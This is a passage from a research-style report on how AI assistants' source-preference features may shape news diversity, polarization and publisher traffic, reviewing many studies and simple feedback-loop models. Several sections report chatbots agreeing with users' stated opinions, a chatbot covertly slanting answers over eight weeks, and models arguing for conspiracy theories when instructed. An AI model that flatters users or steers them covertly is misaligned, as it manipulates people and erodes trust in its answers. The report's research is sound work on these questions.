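| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Opened from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited in all web browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

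In 2020, Google showed people on the political left and right much the same outlets. The gap in political leaning between what the two sides were shown was close to the difference between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. People chose outlets closer to their own politics when they clicked, and did so even more when they browsed freely. The gap in everything they visited that year matched the difference between Fox News and the further-right Breitbart.

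Unreliable news followed a similar pattern. In 2020, fewer than 1% of the result pages the average participant saw contained an unreliable news site, but such sites made up about 2% of the news results they opened. That year, 7% of participants accounted for 90% of the visits from Google to unreliable news sites.

Part of the small difference in what Google showed people came from the searches they typed. In 2020, for instance, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning results than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for search wording.

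Page layout can also strengthen or weaken people's tendency to choose news that suits their politics. In *Understanding How News Recommender Systems Influence Selective Exposure*, Seddik, Knudsen and colleagues gave 744 Americans a mock news site with 50 articles on its front page. Articles that suited a participant's politics attracted more interest when they were large and at the top, and less when they were small and at the bottom. All the articles came from *The Washington Post*, so participants were responding to which party the headline favoured, rather than to the source. Still, the result suggests that a source-preference feature that moves preferred sources up a page will influence what people open, even if it removes nothing.

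### Feeds built from people's own choices

Social media feeds combine both kinds of personalisation, because users choose whom to follow and an algorithm ranks what those accounts post. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured the political mix of what every active adult Facebook user in the United States saw in mid-2020. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those that leaned the other way.

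About a fifth of Facebook users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, which is more one-sided than Google's results. But politics and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. Most of the content from like-minded sources was ordinary posts from friends and groups who happened to have similar politics.

Following an outlet on social media can change what people read outside their feed. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative outlets. The offers substantially changed the slant of the news sites people visited. A source-preference feature could have a similar effect because it also lets people choose an outlet once and keep receiving its stories.

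But Facebook's algorithm worked against some of those choices. Levy found that it was less likely to show people posts from outlets they disagreed with, even when they had subscribed to them. A preference stated to an AI assistant likewise competes with the model's latent preferences. However, those favour much the same sources for everyone, whereas Facebook's algorithm favoured outlets that suited the individual user.

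Newer evidence suggests that people's explicit choices can be less partisan than their feeds. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) ran a large field experiment on Facebook, using a simple interface that prompted people to actively choose their news outlets. This led to a lasting reduction in the partisan slant of the outlets they followed and brought their feeds closer to their stated preferences. When the interface also gave information about the outlets, people chose substantially more reliable ones. The changes also affected what people read outside Facebook.

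Those users had presumably built up their old lists a click at a time, and deliberately reviewing the whole list let them correct it. Google's Favorites feature, by contrast, turned existing follows into preferences without asking people to reconsider them. A setup screen that presented a range of outlets, with information about each, would be closer to what Braghieri and colleagues tested. People may also make more balanced choices when they know researchers are watching, but that would not easily explain why the effect lasted.

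Rankings based on clicks seem to do worse than explicit choices. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. After reading posts from the engagement-based feed, users felt better about their own political side and worse about the other. The ranking therefore showed people more divisive posts than their choices of whom to follow would have. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, and likewise treat engagement as at best an indirect sign of the values people say they hold. An assistant that inferred trusted sources from clicks could make the same mistake.

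### Did the narrowing change people's minds?

Large experiments have mostly found that changing a feed affects what people see much more than what they think. For three months around the 2020 election, Nyhan and colleagues made posts from like-minded sources less prominent for some of 23,377 consenting Facebook users. These sources made up 36.2% of what those users saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

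Users partly offset the reduction in like-minded posts by engaging with a larger share of those they still saw. Content from opposing sources rose only modestly, and sources that leaned neither way filled more of the gap. For ethical reasons, the researchers also chose to make feeds less one-sided rather than more, so their result offers little evidence about what would happen if a feature narrowed the news of someone who already read a balanced mix of sources.

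*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that. Its four experiments, with 8,883 people, used a copy of YouTube's interface with recommendations taken from the real site. After each video on gun control or the minimum wage, participants in the main experiments chose the next from a list of four. In the slanted version, most of the four took the same side as the video just watched, and in the balanced version each side had the same number of videos.

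The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their attitudes. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from longer use or on a small number of susceptible people. The first video, which the researchers assigned, did influence moderates.

*Putting filter bubble effects to the test*, by contrast, found an effect on attitudes. Its experiments, with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States, used a working news recommender that selected stories by each person's political orientation and interest in politics. In both countries, a recommender biased towards users' political preferences increased ideological polarization. The results may differ partly because this system matched stories to the person, while Liu's matched videos to the last one watched. Neither study is enough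 to settle the question yet.

The effects of opposing news are easier to find when people consume it over a longer period or in larger amounts. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, ran a field experiment with Fox News viewers and found that they learned from the other side's news and became more moderate in their views. In Türkiye, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, exposed people to online outlets from across the political divide for seven months. Participants read more of the outlets they were given, whichever side they came from, and there was some evidence of ideological moderation.

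Familiarity with an outlet may explain why this result differs from Jo's, whose users ended up with more radical views when they read randomly assigned outlets. His users got a different random outlet from one day to the next, so they had little time to learn how each one slanted the news, whereas participants in Türkiye had seven months. If so, opposing news helps most when people read the same outlet long enough to understand it. No experiment has yet tested this explanation across both settings.

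These studies suggest that source-preference features do the most harm when they displace an opposing outlet that someone was reading. Removing one of several like-minded sources would make less difference. Most people already read little opposing news, so many users would lose little of it.

### From a list of links to a single answer

The reassuring findings about search come from a system that barely personalized its results. Assistants can personalize much more, as shown by the large effect of a publisher preference stored in memory. What people saw on Google also depended partly on how they worded their searches, and users don't fully control that wording when an assistant writes the searches.

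An assistant also takes over the choice of which pages to read, which can widen a selective person's reading. Suppose ten pages are available on a political question, and a reader is three times as likely to open any given page from their own side as one from the other. The table compares what this reader gets from opening pages in a list and from an answer that uses all ten equally, with the effective number of sides in brackets.

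| Pages from own side and other side | Own side's share when opening links | Own side's share of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 75% (1.60) | 50% (2.00) |
| 8 and 2 | 92% (1.17) | 80% (1.47) |
| 10 and 0 | 100% (1.00) | 100% (1.00) |

An assistant's answer is more balanced than the set of pages a reader would click on, as long as the assistant gathers pages from both sides. Robertson and colleagues found that much of the partisan sorting happened when people chose which results to click, so an answer written without a source preference could remove some of it. But this advantage shrinks as a source preference makes the pages more one-sided, and disappears once the preference excludes the other side.

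The reader would also find the exclusion harder to notice. On a results page, people can see from a rival outlet's headline that another account exists, and can open it if the subject becomes important to them. An answer written from a restricted search gives no sign of other accounts unless the assistant mentions them. Such an answer is closer to the secret sorting in Dylko's experiment, even if the user chose the restriction. A feature that only labels or adds links below an otherwise unchanged answer is much more like the older tools.

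Jo's argument also applies less well to an answer that blends several outlets. His readers could usually see an outlet's name in the article and adjust for its slant. A reader who trusts *The New York Times* and can allow for its leanings may not be able to tell which sentences of an AI summary come from it and which from other pages or the model's training. The blend's slant is then unfamiliar, even though the reader knows every outlet on their list. An assistant could preserve some of the reader's ability to adjust by naming the outlet beside each disputed claim, but experiments with AI search would be needed to show whether readers would use those names.

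## Do AI answers change how widely people read and what they believe?

A one-sided question can lead a chatbot to give a one-sided answer even if nobody has set a source preference. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether people ask a chatbot more one-sided questions than they ask a search engine. The 115 American participants each researched a disputed policy, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay about it. Some used an ordinary search page, some a chatbot built on GPT-4, and some the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems searched the same 47 documents on each policy: 18 in favour, 20 against and nine neutral.

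For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of queries that leaned against their existing view from the share that leaned towards it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for the search page, 15 for the chatbot and 16 for the chatbot with links. Participants typed only three or four queries each, so a typical chatbot user asked about half a question more from their own side than from the other. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write to a chatbot much as they talk to a person, using fuller and more opinionated sentences. One participant, for example, complained about greedy, overpriced colleges while asking about student debt.

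The effect on opinions was mixed. Participants' stated attitudes hardly changed, and their essays favoured their own side by about the same amount whichever system they had used. But everyone then read two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it. On a five-point scale, people who had used the search page agreed with the supporting article 0.8 points more than with the opposing one. For chatbot users, the gap was 1.8 or 1.9 points. This was the only one of five polarization measures on which both chatbots clearly differed from the search page. Each group had only about 40 people.

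In a second experiment, 148 new participants used a chatbot that secretly either shared or opposed their view. The researchers compared them with the 75 people who had already used a neutral chatbot. The table's figures for queries and essays show, in percentage points, how far each leaned towards the person's own side.

| Chatbot | Lean of queries | Lean of essays | Attitude shift towards own side (six-point scale) | Extra agreement with the friendly article (five-point scale) |
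|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 42.9 | 51.7 | 0.27 | 2.44 |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 34.8 | 0.00 | 1.84 |
| Opposed the user | 12.3 | 15.6 | 0.08 | 1.51 |

People asked far more one-sided questions when the chatbot agreed with them. Their attitudes also hardened slightly, though the difference from the neutral group narrowly missed statistical significance. The neutral group came from the earlier experiment, so the comparison was not fully randomized. The chatbot that disagreed with people had little effect on what they asked.

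Participants seemed to miss the chatbot's slant when it matched their own views. Those whose chatbot agreed with them did not rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one, while those whose chatbot disagreed with them noticed that it was slanted against their views.

To build the agreeing chatbot, the researchers removed the documents that argued against the user's view, much as a restrictive source list might. But they also told the model to lean towards that view, so the experiment can't show how much removing the documents mattered by itself.

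### Beliefs shape the search terms

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies of the same problem with 9,906 people. In the simplest ones, people rated their beliefs about a topic such as caffeine or nuclear energy and then wrote a search term to learn more. Those who thought caffeine was healthy were a little more likely to search for its benefits. The correlation between belief and search term was weak but consistent, from 0.13 to 0.24 across six topics. It was 0.34 in a study where people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had been looking for confirmation.

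The search terms people use could greatly affect what they believe. Leung and Urminsky told some people to search Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad", and used similarly opposed terms for five other topics. Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. ChatGPT's answers to similar pairs of questions produced gaps of about half a standard deviation for nuclear energy, crime and petrol prices, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view. When the researchers showed everyone the same results under different search terms, beliefs did not differ, so the wording of the search term was not enough to cause the gaps.

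These figures overstate the effect when people choose their own search terms, because most people don't choose such one-sided ones. In a study of 751 people, half searched for information about caffeine in their own words and half used the term "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people who started one point apart ended up about 0.64 points apart on average if they used their own terms, and 0.55 if they both used the broad one. The direction of people's own search terms accounted for only about 7% of the link between their beliefs before and after searching.

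Warnings only partly helped. When Leung and Urminsky asked people, before they searched, to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs, the gap in beliefs between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks fell from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale. In a small study of 130 people, making a second search didn't weaken the link between old and new beliefs. People can't learn what other results contain just by imagining them. Few people had also set out to confirm what they believed, so they may not have thought a warning about bias applied to them.

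A chatbot answer that covers several perspectives can change people's views without seeming less useful to them. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got a 250-word answer written to be as relevant as possible, and the other half got one of the same length written to cover several perspectives. People who got the broader answer came away with a more favourable view of ageing, by 0.58 points, and found the answer just as useful and relevant. This doesn't show that their new beliefs were more accurate.

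A one-sided source list could add to the effect of a one-sided question. Someone who asks about the dangers of nuclear power and restricts the search to environmental groups has narrowed the answer through both the question and the sources. But Sharma's chatbot searched with the user's question, whereas current assistants write their own search queries. A model that turns a loaded question into several neutral searches might remove some of the slant, while one that also draws on the user's saved opinions might add more.

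### Readers of The Washington Post saw more topics

The largest experiment suggests the opposite. Lee and colleagues studied 37,561 people who searched *The Washington Post*'s website in October and early November 2024. All of them got the usual list of articles, and 10,922 also got an AI answer above the list that cited up to five articles. The researchers counted each opened article or displayed answer as one unit of information, split among the topics it covered. They then compared the quarter of topics that reached the most readers with the rest.

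| Measure | Usual results | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the most widely read topics, per person | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Information on other topics, per person | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| The same, counting only opened articles | 4.58 | 4.61 |
| Effective number of topics across all readers | 44.4 | 46.4 |

Readers took in 69% more information on the most widely read topics, so they had more in common. They took in 95% more on other topics, so the widely read topics' share of the total fell from 50% to 46%. People can therefore have more in common and also read more widely, provided they take in more information overall.

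It is less certain whether people took this information in. The displayed answers account for 98% of the increase in shared information, and the articles people opened were no more varied for the average reader than before. The researchers counted every displayed answer, read or not, and gave it the same weight as a full article. Yet the answers came to only 126 words per person, compared with more than 1,800 words in the articles the same group opened. People spent 22% longer on each search, though, which suggests that many read at least part of the answers.

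Lee and colleagues still found a gain when they measured it differently, but its size varied. It fell from about one topic per reader to 0.6 when they counted an answer as half an article, and to 0.3 when they refitted the model that sorted articles into topics. The per-reader figures leave out anyone who saw fewer than two articles or answers. Because displayed answers counted toward that minimum, 61% of the people who got them were included, compared with 30% of the others. The included readers in the two groups may therefore have differed, even though the newspaper had assigned people to the groups at random.

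The experiment's main limitation as evidence about source preferences is that every participant searched the same newspaper's archive, as if they all had the same source list with a single entry. It shows that people confined to one publisher can still come across a wider range of topics, but it didn't measure the range of views. Articles on taxes, schools, crime, housing and trade count as five topics even if they all share an outlook, while five articles that disagree about a tax cut count as one.

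On the open web, AI answers may give readers less variety. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 Google searches covering 243 countries and found that the text of AI results was less varied than that of traditional results in every category of question. The AI results also linked less often to sites with little traffic. Aral and colleagues compared AI answers with traditional results, whereas *The Washington Post* kept the results and added answers to them. AI answers may therefore add variety for readers who also use the traditional results and reduce it for those who stop at the answer.

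Many people seem to stop at the AI summary. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which Google users clicked on a traditional result in 8% of visits when they saw an AI summary and 15% when they didn't. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of questions than others, so the summaries may not be the only cause of the gap.

### Eight weeks of slant and one open argument

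A narrow set of sources will usually tilt an answer only slightly, but a regular user may see that tilt hundreds of times. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something similar in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

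Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, in which people have to listen to an AI argue, probably exaggerate the danger to democracy.

The true effect of the hidden slant could be zero or several times larger than the estimate. If the three groups were equal in size, the formula in the previous section gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.12 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier opinions would lower it. The slant also appeared only when the policy came up, so people may have seen little of it. A source preference, by contrast, could affect answers on every subject in the news.

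Other experiments also suggest that a mild lean does little. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable persuasion when models discussed an issue naturally, but a clear effect when researchers told them to argue a side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message the model had written. A search answer that someone reads once is closer to the fixed message. However, at least 36% of a conversation's persuasive effect remained a month later.

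Two studies suggest that AI persuades people mainly through the information it supplies, which gives more cause for concern about its sources. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, analysed nearly 19,000 conversations and found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because they supplied more information more quickly. *Just the Facts* (2026) found much the same in conversations about conspiracy theories. An AI that only offered relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. An AI that had to argue without evidence did much worse.

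If AI answers persuade people mainly through the facts they contain, a source preference could influence people by changing which facts they see, even when the answers aren't meant to persuade. The effect would probably be largest on narrow factual questions that a few documents can settle, and smallest on familiar policy disputes, where most people have already heard the main arguments.

Small shifts can also matter more for a population than for any one person. Velez's chatbot opposed each person's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in different directions. A latent source preference would push everyone who asked about the policy the same way. A shift of one percentage point among 100 million users is a million people, which could decide a close referendum. Users choose different source lists, so the effects of those lists would partly cancel out in the total, although the two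 sides might drift further apart.

### Do assistants pull people towards the centre?

Some writers expect AI to repair political divisions. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language models a "technocratising force" because they shift influence back to experts after social media moved it towards the public. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea for the *Financial Times* in March 2026. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he used tens of thousands of survey responses about politics and society to examine how popular chatbots shape political conversations, and found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions.

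Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that in Burn-Murdoch's results Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while the GPT models, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. Grok therefore moved most people to the right but made conservative hardliners more moderate.

Burn-Murdoch's evidence is about what chatbots would do with people of various opinions, and includes no actual people. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, calls the analysis a simulation but finds its conclusion persuasive. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" as social science. A chatbot that gives moderate answers will moderate its users' views only if they accept those answers and don't get more agreeable ones by telling it what they think.

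Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave opinionated statements to five older chatbots, and all five tended to agree with them. Instructions can still override a model's moderate habits. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The conversations could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for it.

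The "centre" in these claims can also shift with the policies already in force. Karlgren (2026), in *Forskare*, reports a study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that placed five of six language models in the political centre and one far from it. But ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when it was already in force, and about 34% of the time when the same trade-off appeared as a new proposal. Some apparent moderation may therefore be a preference for existing policy. Someone who wants to abolish a policy in one country could get less support from a chatbot than someone who opposes introducing it in another, even if both hold the same view.

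Expert opinion and the political centre can also differ widely. On trade or vaccines, experts may largely agree on a position that only part of the public shares. A model that followed the experts would move people towards the evidence, but this might move them away from the centre.

Experiments on real people give the moderation claim some support. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that conversations meant to strengthen those views did so. This fits the claim better than Sharma's result, in which an agreeing chatbot seemed to harden attitudes slightly. People may also resist persuasion less when it comes from an AI. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), everyone chatted with a language model, but some thought they were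 talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine.

More moderate views don't necessarily make people more tolerant. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI messages could moderate some people's attitudes, but had weaker and less consistent effects on how they treated political opponents. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but finds no evidence yet that it persuades people on a large scale in real life.

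The claim is most convincing for factual beliefs that good evidence contradicts, when an assistant uses its default settings. It is much weaker for disputes about values, and no one has shown that AI has made the public as a whole more moderate. A source list might weaken the effect further by removing evidence that would have changed someone's mind. But in the Truth Social test described earlier, completely different sources led to mostly similar answers, which suggests that a model's answers can stay partly the same whatever it cites.

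### Moderation can look like uniformity

If an assistant draws everyone towards the same moderate position, people become less extreme but also more alike. Hvylya reports that the journalist Dylan Matthews calls language models "epistemically converging", meaning that they bring people's pictures of reality closer together. He sees this as the opposite of what social media did. Someone worried about monoculture could object to this same convergence.

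A simple model shows why the two go together. Let $x$ be a person's opinion on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), and suppose an assistant moves them a fraction $w$ of the way towards its own position $c$. The new opinion is

$$x' = (1-w)\,x + w\,c$$

The gap between any two users of that assistant shrinks by the same fraction $w$, whether $c$ is moderate, extreme, right or wrong.

The result changes if people get their information from different sources. The table compares one shared assistant, at −1, with source lists of moderate outlets on each person's own side, at −3 for people on the left and 3 for people on the right. In both cases $w$ is 0.25.

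| Starting opinion | With the shared assistant | With moderate outlets on the person's own side |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −6.25 | −6.75 |
| −2 | −1.75 | −2.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 5.75 | 6.75 |

The people at either end become less extreme in both cases. But the gap between the average person on the left and the average person on the right falls from 10 to 7.5 with the shared assistant, and only to 9 with the separate lists. Source preferences could therefore let people moderate their views while keeping more of their differences, which is roughly what we would expect from Jo's experiment with familiar news outlets. The two people who started near the centre move slightly outwards, which is a drawback of even moderate lists.

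Agreement that rests on many independent sources is not a monoculture, but users of a shared assistant may all accept the same mistake. Aral and colleagues cite two randomized experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. They also cite a large experiment in which adding links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were incorrect or invented.

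If people choose assistants that suit their politics, their views could converge on several positions instead of one. Conservatives who used Grok and progressives who used ChatGPT might each become less extreme but still form two large groups with different views. The members of each group would then share their assistant's mistakes.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment has randomly assigned people source-preference lists and then tracked what they read and believed. Sharma's agreeing chatbot used fewer sources but was also instructed to take a side. Lee's readers saw different displays but the same publisher. The experiments on publisher preferences in an assistant's memory measured citations and had no human readers. Comparing people who set a preference with people who don't wouldn't settle the question, because those who choose partisan sources probably had stronger views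 to begin with.

A better experiment would ask everyone to choose a list and then activate the lists of a randomly selected group, so that people with and without an active list had similar preferences. The lists could work as labels, boosts or restrictions. Another group could get someone else's list, to separate the effect of having fewer sources from the effect of having sources they like. Researchers would need to save the questions as well as the answers, since Sharma's results suggest that people may change what they ask when the assistant agrees with them.

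The two kinds of range would need separate analyses. For range per reader, researchers can calculate each person's range and compare the averages. Range across readers is measured for a whole group, so they would have to pool the reading within each group and compare groups of equal size.

Effects on reading should be fairly easy to detect, but effects on belief could require a very large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as the 0.034 standard deviations in Velez's experiment, each group would need about

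$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8}{0.034}\right)^2 \approx 13{,}600$$

people. Measuring opinions beforehand would help. If people's earlier and later opinions had a correlation of 0.8, about 4,900 per group would be enough. Google or OpenAI could recruit that many users easily, while most university researchers could not. A smaller study could still test whether people learn different facts, for instance by asking about events that their chosen outlets had ignored.

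## Can source preferences reinforce themselves over time?

A source preference could reinforce itself through three feedback loops. Readers' clicks could lead an assistant to show them more of what they clicked. Citations could bring publishers visits and income, which would pay for more pages to cite. AI-written text could become training data for later models. Researchers have evidence for some steps in each loop, but nobody has traced a source preference through a complete one.

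### Clicks that shape later answers

Suppose an assistant shows a reader 100 links, 20 of them from a preferred source. The reader clicks 20% of the preferred links and 10% of the others, which makes four clicks on the preferred source and eight on the rest. The preferred source had 20% of the links but got 33% of the clicks. If the assistant then matches each source's share of links to its share of clicks, the preferred source starts the next round with 33%. In general, a share $s$ becomes

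$$s' = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

The last column of the table assumes that four other sources split the remaining links equally.

| Round | Preferred source's share of links | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 67% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.5 |

The reader's taste never changes in this example. A constant two-to-one preference is enough, because every round counts it again.

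Google has not said that its system works this way, and a designer could easily stop the loop. With a cap of 40% on any one source, the share would rise from 20% to 33% to 40% and stay there. A fixed bonus that raised a chosen source from 20% to 30%, whatever the reader clicked, would leave it at 30% after a hundred rounds. A designer could also let clicks set only part of each source's share. If half of the share followed clicks and the other half stayed at a default of 20%, the preferred source would level off at about 37%.

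The outcome also depends on whose clicks the assistant learns from. Suppose 30% of readers favour outlet A, and the rest divide equally among B, C, D and E. If each reader's clicks affect only that reader's links, then after four rounds everyone gets 80% of their links from their favourite outlet. This can produce filter bubbles, since the range per reader is only 1.5, but the range across readers is still 4.8. If the assistant instead pools everyone's clicks and shows everyone the same mix, outlet A's share passes half after 20 rounds and levels off at 80%. Pooling can therefore turn a modest lead in popularity into a monoculture, with both ranges ending at 1.5 even though 70% of readers favoured other outlets.

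The studies of page layout and Google searches described earlier support the claim that the links people see affect what they click. It is a supposition that those clicks then affect which links AI answers include later. Social media feeds already rank posts by engagement, but no AI company has published evidence that clicks on a preferred source raise its share of later citations.

A user's list of preferred sources could also reinforce itself, though more slowly. A reader who follows a link to a newspaper may find a button there that adds it to their Google favourites. If they click it, the newspaper's links become more likely to appear in later answers. Subscribing to a newspaper may have the same effect. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described a system that treats the sites a user subscribes to as preferred sources. Each of these steps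 exists, but outsiders don't know how many readers go through all of them.

### Campaigns to be chosen

Publishers have tried to start that loop. Digiday's *Without transparency, publishers can’t tell if Google’s Preferred Sources feature benefits them* reports that the BBC, Vox and *Wired* promoted the feature with instructions for readers, buttons on their sites and social media posts. One head of audience development called it a chance to "put a thumb on the scale".

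Large publishers will collect the most selections, but that alone would not make news more concentrated. If one visitor in a thousand uses the button, a site with 50 million visitors a month gains 50,000 selections, and a site with 50,000 visitors gains 50. The larger site has 1,000 times as many selections, just as it has 1,000 times as many visitors, so the campaigns have reproduced the existing concentration in people's lists without increasing it. Concentration would increase if large publishers persuaded a bigger proportion of their visitors, perhaps because they could afford better campaigns, and would decrease if small outlets had more devoted readers.

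Nobody outside Google can tell which is happening. Six months after the feature's wider release, one publisher's head of search told Digiday that it had brought no meaningful traffic and that Google offered no way to track it. *The Guardian*'s search strategist, Jessie Willms, could count clicks on the paper's button but not how many of those readers went on to choose the paper.

In October 2026 Google began to fill this gap. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google emails site owners how many people chose them* that some owners received a count of the people who had selected their site. One email, shown in a screenshot with the site's name blurred, gave a count of 4,345 and recommended installing the button. Kyle Sutton of *The Washington Post* took the emails as a nudge to do so. In December Google also promised publishers new data on their performance in AI features, in Loew's *Build your audience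 and measure performance with new Search updates* (2026).

Each publisher gets these figures only for itself, so they don't show which outlets lead, how many sources a typical user now has, or whether the same people choose the same combinations. The best evidence on list length is still the early test, in which over half of users picked four or more sources. Google has published nothing on how often people revise their lists. Osborn wrote that users can change their selections at any time, but many people never revisit a setting. Most lists may also be too new to show much of a pattern.

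### Citations, visits and income

Assistants cite some outlets more than others. The cited outlets attract visitors and revenue, and they spend part of that revenue on journalism that assistants can cite. Outlets that assistants ignore would have less to spend. This loop would affect everyone, including readers who have never set a preference.

Carragher and Carley estimated how concentrated American news would become if all visits from unpaid search results passed through Google's AI Overviews and were divided among outlets in proportion to their citations. Concentration, measured by owner, would rise by 33.3%. They compared this with the 9.9% rise from Paramount Skydance's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner in October 2026.

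The 33.3% rise in the HHI in the AI scenario cuts the effective number of owners by a quarter, and the 9.9% rise after the merger cuts it by 9%. A market with the equivalent of eight equal owners would be left with six in the AI scenario and about 7.3 after the merger. Across the 67 countries that Carragher and Carley examined, the AI scenario raised concentration by a median of 26.3%.

The scenario assumes that traffic follows citations, so an outlet with 10% of the citations gets 10% of the search visits. Carragher and Carley had counts of citations and visits from one point in time, but no data showing either changing in response to the other. Readers might skip a frequently cited outlet and click on one they know, or stop using search for news and go directly to a favourite site. The scenario also assumes that AI Overviews currently account for a negligible share of news traffic. If their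 share is already large, some of the predicted rise has already happened and is part of the baseline.

Most readers don't follow citations. Carragher and Carley report that people click on an estimated one in twenty AI citation links, a far lower rate than in ordinary search. They base this on a 2026 field experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, which is stronger evidence than the comparisons of searches with and without AI summaries described earlier.

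An outlet can therefore lose readers even as its share of search visits grows, if total visits fall enough. If search visits to all news sites fall from 100 million to 50 million while one outlet's share rises from 20% to 30%, its visits fall from 20 million to 15 million. Recent figures show falling totals. TechCentral.ie's *British news sites lose 26% of traffic in a year* (2026) reports that the 20 largest sites together lost about a quarter of their traffic and that none of them grew. The article attributes the decline to AI search, but the figures alone don't separate its effect from other causes.

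Forecasts are even less certain. Press Gazette reports that Google referrals to eight leading British publishers fell by 7.1% in one quarter of 2025, and that the publishers' trade association projected that referrals would halve by the third quarter of 2027. That projection assumes that one quarter's loss repeats nine times.

Falling traffic could concentrate the market even if it hurt every publisher. Producing news has high fixed costs, since an investigation costs the same whether a thousand people read it or a million. Suppose a large outlet needs 10 million search visits to cover its costs and a small one needs 300,000. A drop from 20 million to 15 million leaves the large outlet with a smaller profit, but a drop from 400,000 to 200,000 forces the small one to cut its reporting or close. Carragher and Carley expect economies of scale to push the market this way, but they argue from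 economic theory and did not measure closures.

The last step, from income back to visibility, has some support. Rijo (2026), in *Publishers spent $113m in one month buying back their search traffic*, puts publishers' spending on paid search at $113 million in July 2026, up 274% in three years. This money buys advertisements rather than citations, but the visitors it brings can click a preference button, and a publisher with little money can't afford these visitors.

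One force working against the loop is AI companies' need for fresh reporting, since a model's training data doesn't include today's news. An analysis by the media-software company Muck Rack, cited in Columbia Journalism Review, found that AI models cited journalism 49% of the time when users asked about recent events. This need gives the companies a reason to pay for news, though not necessarily for a wide range of it. At the time, Google was seeking licences from only about twenty outlets.

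Publishers can also reduce their dependence on citations. BBC's *Publishers fear AI summaries are hitting online traffic* reports that the newspaper group Reach has built newsletters and sends WhatsApp alerts to millions of people so that readers come to it directly. A source-preference feature could serve the same purpose within search by giving an outlet's readers some influence over whether they see it.

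### Small outlets that the default ignores

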